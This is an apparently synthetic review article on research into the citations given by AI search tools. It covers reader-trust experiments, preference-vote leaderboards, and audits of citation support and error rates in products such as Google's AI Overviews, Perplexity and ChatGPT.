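The hedging studies leave out the questions that a model declined to answer. In the experiments by Yona and colleagues, models declined about 1% of questions with the ordinary prompt and 10% when told to express uncertainty. If a model declines its most doubtful questions, fewer remain on which its hedging could fail. Studies should therefore report how often the model declined alongside its hedging score, and have people check whether the pages really lacked the answer.

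### What citations and warnings do to trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest of the experiments on readers discussed here. They recruited 4,927 people in the United States, matched to the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity, and showed each person answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers randomly varied what appeared with it. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

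| Change in presentation | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Reference links, compared with none | +0.091 |
| One bad link among the references, compared with all good links | −0.021 (not significant) |
| Coloured highlighting of certainty, compared with none | −0.157 |
| Only uncertain statements highlighted, compared with certain and uncertain ones | −0.338 |
| A low share of users who found it helpful, compared with a high share | −0.213 |

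Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and readers didn't react when one of the links was broken or irrelevant. Only one link in each answer was bad, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would accept an answer whose citations were all false.

The question about government policy to fight inflation is perhaps the most worrying case. Google's answer confused inflation with deflation. It recommended higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about fighting deflation. The references still significantly raised trust in the answer, even though the cited article's title pointed to the mistake.

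The result on uncertainty is harder to interpret. Li and Aral describe the highlighting as a display of the AI's confidence, but they chose the colours themselves, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims where they had found conflicting evidence online. Readers who trusted an answer less after seeing orange may just have responded sensibly to a warning.

Nobody saw green highlighting alone, so the experiment also doesn't show that signs of high confidence reduce trust, although the paper's summary suggests they do. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the figures in the table imply that nearly all the loss of trust came from the version with only orange. Adding green seems to have roughly cancelled that loss.

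Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how readers rate replies when every citation is bad. Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own and rated GPT-4's replies from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either pages Google found for the reply or random pages from other participants' questions.

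Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers estimate that relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones 0.27 less, or about 0.13. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they don't report a direct test of the 0.13-point gain. The analysis also seems to treat about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which would make small differences look more certain than they are.

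Participants rarely checked citations. They moved the mouse over one, which revealed its web address, in 193 of the 1,976 replies that had citations. Trust was lower for those replies, but people may have checked because they already had doubts, which is how Ding and colleagues mostly interpret the result. People who checked a random citation didn't trust the next few replies any less.

The results of the two experiments are reasonably consistent. Readers overlooked one bad link among several good ones, but they trusted answers less when all the links were irrelevant. Both studies date from early 2024, when cited AI answers were still new to many people, and readers may since have become more careful or more complacent. Both measured self-reported trust, not whether people acted on a false answer.

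### What preference votes can measure

Many public leaderboards rank models by users' votes on which of two answers to the same question is better. Search Arena, a 2025 dataset from Miroyan and colleagues, contains about 12,000 such votes on search-integrated models. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Ding and colleagues found no clear benefit from five citations over one, but their participants rated single replies. People may notice a longer list of sources more when two answers are side by side.

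A developer who optimises for votes therefore has a reason to add citations whether or not they support anything. The same developer could have a reason to leave out warnings about uncertainty. If readers trust an answer less when it mentions a conflict between sources, they may vote for a rival answer that omits the conflict. This is a guess, because Li and Aral didn't collect votes, but their participants were less willing to share answers with highlighting.

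Votes remain useful for judging qualities that readers can see, such as clarity, length and whether an answer addresses the question. But voters can't reward accurate citations that they don't open, so evaluators have to check the citations first and use votes only to choose among the systems that pass.

Experiments on trust need to measure trust in supported and unsupported claims separately, because higher trust is a good result only when it is warranted. Suppose readers rate their trust in supported claims at 5.2 out of 7 and in unsupported claims at 5.1. After a designer adds warnings, the ratings fall to 5.0 and 3.8. Average trust has fallen from 5.15 to 4.4, which would look like a failure in most of these experiments. But the gap between supported and unsupported claims has grown from 0.1 to 1.2, so readers are much better at telling which claims to believe.

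## Audits of search products in public use

In an audit, researchers send queries to a product that the public already uses and judge its answers. They can't control which pages the product retrieves, and the company may change the product during the test. But audits test the answers that users get, so many of the error rates in the news come from them. Those rates range from about one claim in nine to nearly every relevant statement in an answer, partly because researchers ask different questions and count different things.

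### Citation precision and recall in 2023

Citation precision and recall for search products come from Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Between late February and late March 2023, the Stanford researchers submitted 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries came from 12 sets of varying difficulty, including old Google searches, how-to questions, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. For one set, the researchers monitored a Reddit forum and submitted each new question within five minutes, before a search engine could index the thread.

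The judges were 34 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. They first rated each answer's fluency and usefulness without seeing its citations. They then set aside sentences that made no claim about the world and judged whether the cited pages supported each remaining sentence. Obvious claims, such as "The Pope is Catholic", also needed a citation. Several pages could together support one sentence.

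| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). These averages weight each product equally, and without YouChat, whose recall was very low, average recall would be 65%. The workers still rated YouChat's answers the most useful. Bing Chat came first for precision but third for recall.

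Recall also varied with the type of query. It averaged 65.9% for Google searches that a short phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph could answer, and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. For 250 of the answers, three workers made each judgment, and pairs of workers agreed more than 82% of the time, uncorrected for chance. The results are now dated, but later audits still use the definitions.

### Tracing quotations and answering questions about the news

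In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a quotation (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and chose an excerpt from each article by hand. They gave every excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They checked by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and address.

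Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free equivalents, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. Error pages came up for 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations.

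The researchers only used excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. This gives the audit a baseline, but Google was certain to meet it, because the researchers excluded every excerpt it failed on, including any that a chatbot might have traced. The result is good evidence that the tools failed at something an ordinary search engine could do. It doesn't show how often they answer normal questions wrongly, and the researchers accept that their queries may not reflect typical use.

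The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used more ordinary questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages.

A study of four AI assistants found at least one significant problem in 45% of their answers. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

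The 45% also depends on which problems count as significant. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that the share rises to 81% when lesser problems are included. Journalists probably know the stories better than crowd workers would, but their employers have an interest in the outcome. The EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism (EBU, 2025). The journalists' judgments may still be right, but they would be more convincing if a second group of judges with no such interest agreed with them.

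An earlier BBC study found significant problems in more than half of the answers it checked, according to the broadcaster DW. The EBU and BBC report improvement since then, but warn that the results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with the BBC's own. The EBU planned to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

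### One-sided and overconfident answers

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether answers leave out one side of an argument, along with several properties of citations. They used scripts to submit 303 questions to nine search and research tools through the tools' public websites. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of controversies, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 did most of the judging. The results date from August 2025, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

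The debate questions lean towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5 labels each statement in the answer as for, against or neutral towards the position in the question. An answer is one-sided if it has no statements for the position or no statements against it. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and its tone also scores 5 out of 5 for confidence.

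| Tool | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements with no support | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
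| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

Copilot's answers were nearly always one-sided, but none counted as overconfident. An answer counts as overconfident only if it is one-sided and scores 5 for tone, so a one-sided answer that scores 4 is excluded. The measure also ignores whether the answer was right, so it doesn't test calibration.

One-sidedness is also a crude measure. An answer can pass with a single opposing sentence, and a question that starts with "why" calls for reasons on one side. Where the evidence strongly favours one position, a balanced answer might mislead more than a one-sided one. But the measure detects a kind of omission that ordinary support checks miss, and differences between tools on the same questions are informative.

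The 97.5% for Perplexity is hard to reconcile with its other results. Its reports averaged 30 statements, and GPT-5 labelled only about seven of them relevant. If 97.5% of those had no support in any listed source, there was only about one relevant statement with support for every six reports. Yet each report had roughly six citations, and 58% of them, or three to four, were accurate. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that GPT-5 had labelled irrelevant, a label meant for things like greetings and introductions. Errors in the automatic labelling seem a more likely explanation. When people repeated 100 of the support judgments, their answers had a correlation of only 0.62 with GPT-5's.

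### Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the source of the claim that one in nine statements in AI Overviews lacks support. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, collected the searches Google listed as trending in the United States. They ran 55,393 queries from servers in Virginia, each in a new browser with no search history. An overview appeared for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries.

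The researchers then downloaded the pages that each overview cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, compared each one with the full text of those pages, and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page reports | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m.; the pages give that time only for 2025 | 4.4% |
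| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one page agrees and another has 2023 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon; a cited page explains that it loops around without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival; no cited page mentions AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0%. Most of these claims are missing from the cited pages, and some may well be true. The test is lenient in one respect, because a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if the sentence making the claim cites the wrong page.

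### What could change the 11%

The researchers did not download pages from social media and video sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which made up 14.2% of the references. If a video was the only source for a claim, the claim counted as unsupported. Xu and colleagues found 5,658 omitted or incorrect claims in overviews that cited at least one such site. It is very unlikely that the missing pages supported all of these claims, but if they did, the overall rate would fall to 5.3%, which is the lower limit after allowing for this source of error.

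Cited pages also changed before the researchers read them. The pages supported only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category, mostly because the queries were about the weather. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the researchers downloaded the pages hours or days later. Queries about school closures had the same problem on a smaller scale.

The human check of the language model's labels suggests that the model raised few false alarms, but it is much weaker evidence about how many errors the model missed. Two people relabelled 100 claims, 20 for each label, and their final decisions matched the model's on 98. They confirmed all 60 of the ambiguous, incorrect and omitted labels. The model labelled 85% of all claims "clear", but the two people checked only 20 of these and disagreed with one. One error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate among "clear" labels of almost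 zero to about 25%.

If 5% of the "clear" claims had no support, the overall rate of unsupported claims would rise from 11% to about 15%, but it would stay at 11% if those claims belonged under "vague". The reviewers also worked from the pages that the model had matched to each claim, so they might have missed a supporting passage elsewhere.

In a sample of 100 overviews, the model's first step missed 273 claims, about a sixth of the total, so they never reached the second step. Nobody knows whether the missing claims had better or worse support than the rest.

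Trending searches are an unusual sample, with sport accounting for 51% of the queries and health for 0.5%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that less topical searches may give different results. Repeated queries had little effect on the support rate, which rose from 89.0% to 89.1% when they gave every distinct query equal weight.

### From claims to whole answers

As with FACTS Grounding, a low error rate per claim can mean a much higher error rate per answer. If an answer makes ten claims and each independently has an 89% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported in only 31% of such answers (0.89¹⁰).

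The same calculation gives 22% for overviews with 13 claims, the average number, but 41.9% of the actual overviews had support for every claim. Variation in length explains part of the difference, because short overviews contain fewer claims that could lack support. Unsupported claims also seem to cluster in certain overviews, such as those about the weather. Sixty-four overviews had no supported claims.

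The same data can therefore produce very different headlines.

| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claims that a cited page contradicts | 2.7% |
| Searches that returned an overview with an unsupported claim | 7.9% |
| Claims without support | 11.0% |
| Claims without clear support | 15.4% |
| Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 58.1% |

The 7.9% is low because most of the searches returned no overview. A company defending its product could cite the 2.7%, and a critic could cite the 58.1%, without either misstating the results.

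### Medical questions

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, in which a language model writes medical questions and then judges whether the cited pages support the answers. In an earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4's judgments agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. It is widely cited for finding that between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. This figure counts whole responses, but Xu and colleagues give it as the share of individual statements without full support, which would be far worse.

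Google's overviews did much worse on medical questions in *Does the Citation Matter?*, an October 2026 study by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues at Northwestern University. The researchers submitted 3,611 questions to Google between 16 and 18 September. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them. HallOumi, a small model trained to check claims against documents, then compared each cited statement with its sources.

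It found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could score. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

People then checked 100 of HallOumi's judgments and disagreed with 19, of which 16 were too strict. After correcting for these errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the scorable statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because people checked only 100 judgments.

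The 47.1% rate also depends on which statements are counted. It excludes 4,996 factual statements with no citation, about a fifth of all text units in the overviews. Counting these as failures, as citation recall does, would lower the rate to 33%. The 47.1% also excludes 2,618 statements for which at least one cited page failed to load and the others gave no support. Depending on what the pages that failed to load contained, the original rate could have been anywhere from 39% to 56%.

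In the spring audit, by contrast, 94.8% of health claims had support. Both studies tested Google's overviews in 2026, but their methods differed. The spring figure comes from only 74 overviews. That audit checked atomic claims and accepted support from any page the overview listed. The autumn study used a different judge and checked longer statements against the pages each one cited.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions explain much of the gap. Their results only weakly support this, since 52.2% of statements were supported in answers to the simplest questions and 46.3% in answers to the most complex. Question difficulty by their measure accounts for about six points, while the gap between the two studies is 38 points even after the correction. Differences in the unit and the judge seem likely to matter more.

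The study also used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for most of the accuracy points lost. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had listed an inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim.

Citation support was almost uncorrelated with the combined score for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored as well as the others. Post-rationalization is one possible reason, but the study can't establish this.

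### The quality of the cited pages

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Most audits focus on support, but both 2026 audits of AI Overviews also rated the sources.

Xu and colleagues rated websites using a published credibility score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook about 0.41. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for links on the first page of results. Social media and similar sites made up half of the first-page links but 14% of the overviews' citations.

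The comparison changes for readers who look only at the top links. The first link averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the overviews on the same queries. The first three links also scored higher than the overviews, and the first five scored almost the same. The scores covered only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the first-page links.

Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews' medical sources with the top five ordinary results and found that the ordinary results met more of the standards for health websites, such as disclosing funding, though the differences were small. The overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more often, while ordinary results included more academic and government health sites. Agnoli and colleagues contrast this with the favourable result from spring, but the spring advantage also disappeared when the comparison was limited to the top five, so the two findings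 differ less than this contrast suggests.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 human-written queries about politics, health and the environment. They found evidence that about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated, including some cited by each product.

Any estimate of the share of cited pages that are AI-written depends on how reliably AI-written text can be recognised. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written pages but also 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 16% of all pages, the true share is about 13%. An AI-written page may also be accurate. An evaluator would need the share of AI-written pages in ordinary search results for the same queries to judge whether AI search cites them unusually often.

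### Why the headline rates differ

| Audit | Queries | Judge | Unit | Headline failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang, early 2023 | 1,450 from 12 varied sets | Crowd workers | Sentence | 48.5% without full support |
| Columbia Journalism Review, February 2025 | 200 news excerpts | Researchers | Whole answer | Over 60% wrong |
| Wu and colleagues, published 2025 | Medical, written by a model | Language model | Whole answer | 50–90% without full support |
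| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News questions | Journalists | Whole answer | 45% with a significant problem |
| Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | 303 debate and expert questions | GPT-5 | Relevant statement | 12.5–97.5% without support, in the tools tabulated above |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | 55,393 trending searches | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Atomic claim | 11.0% without support |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | 3,611 medical questions | HallOumi | Cited statement | 52.9% without support, or 43.3% corrected |

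Some of the largest differences between reported rates come from the unit being counted. The journalists' 45% is about four times the 11% for AI Overviews, but the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of claims. If each answer has ten claims, and each claim has an independent 6% chance of a significant problem, about 46% of answers will have at least one. The two rates also cover different kinds of problem, since an answer can have a significant problem, such as missing context, even if every sentence has a source.

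The choice of questions affects an audit's results even when the judge stays the same. Agnoli and colleagues cite an evaluation by Oumi, HallOumi's maker, which the *New York Times* featured. It found support for 67% of statements in AI Overviews on non-medical questions, compared with 47.1% for the medical ones. Some audits use questions designed to cause errors. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that one audit of five health chatbots used adversarial prompts, so its results are weak evidence of how the chatbots perform in routine use.

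An audit's average depends on which products it includes. YouChat affected the average in 2023, as Gemini did in the journalists' study. The date also matters, because companies replace the models behind their products every few months. Some of the fall from 48.5% in 2023 to 11.0% in 2026 is probably progress, but those two audits share no products, queries or judges, and the later one counts smaller units. An audit that repeated the 2023 queries and instructions on current products would be far better evidence of progress.

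### The audits by the standards of retrieval research

TREC's topics were never a random sample of what people search for. This did little harm when comparing systems, because every system was tested on the same topics. Estimating an absolute rate requires a sample that represents real use, and only the companies have the complete search logs. Nearly half of the 2023 queries came from old Google searches, and answers to these tended to have better citation recall than answers to the other sets. A different mix of queries would therefore have changed the 51.5% figure even if the products had stayed the same. Auditors can partly solve this by reporting results for each type of query separately, so that readers can weight them to match their own use.

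The audits also rely on few judgments of each item, unlike Voorhees's test, which used three assessors per topic. The 2023 audit collected three judgments for only 250 of its answers, and the larger audits since then have used people mainly to check samples of about 100 automatic judgments. Human and automatic judgments can differ substantially. In the autumn medical study, people judged 67% of 100 statements to be supported, while HallOumi classified 54% of the same statements as supported.

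Judgments of old answers are almost useless for evaluating new ones because the answers change so much. When a trending query produced an AI Overview on two successive occasions on different days, the wording was identical in 0.06% of cases and the list of cited pages in 0.24%. The human judgments from the 2023 study and the data from both 2026 audits of AI Overviews are public, so an auditor could still use the old answers to check a new judge before running it on current ones. If the new judge scores the same text ten points higher than the original judge did, that difference shouldn't count as an improvement in the product.

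The audits' main shortcoming is the lack of an adequate baseline. The Tow Center's test had one, but Google was certain to pass it, and the 2026 audits compared the quality of sources but not of answers. None of the audits appears to include cited answers by human writers to the same questions, although TREC included a human run in its question answering track as early as 2005. Journalists could write short cited answers to a few hundred trending queries, and judges could assess these and Google's answers without knowing which were which. Google's 11% rate of unsupported claims would look fairly ordinary if the journalists' rate were 8%, but poor if it were only 1%.
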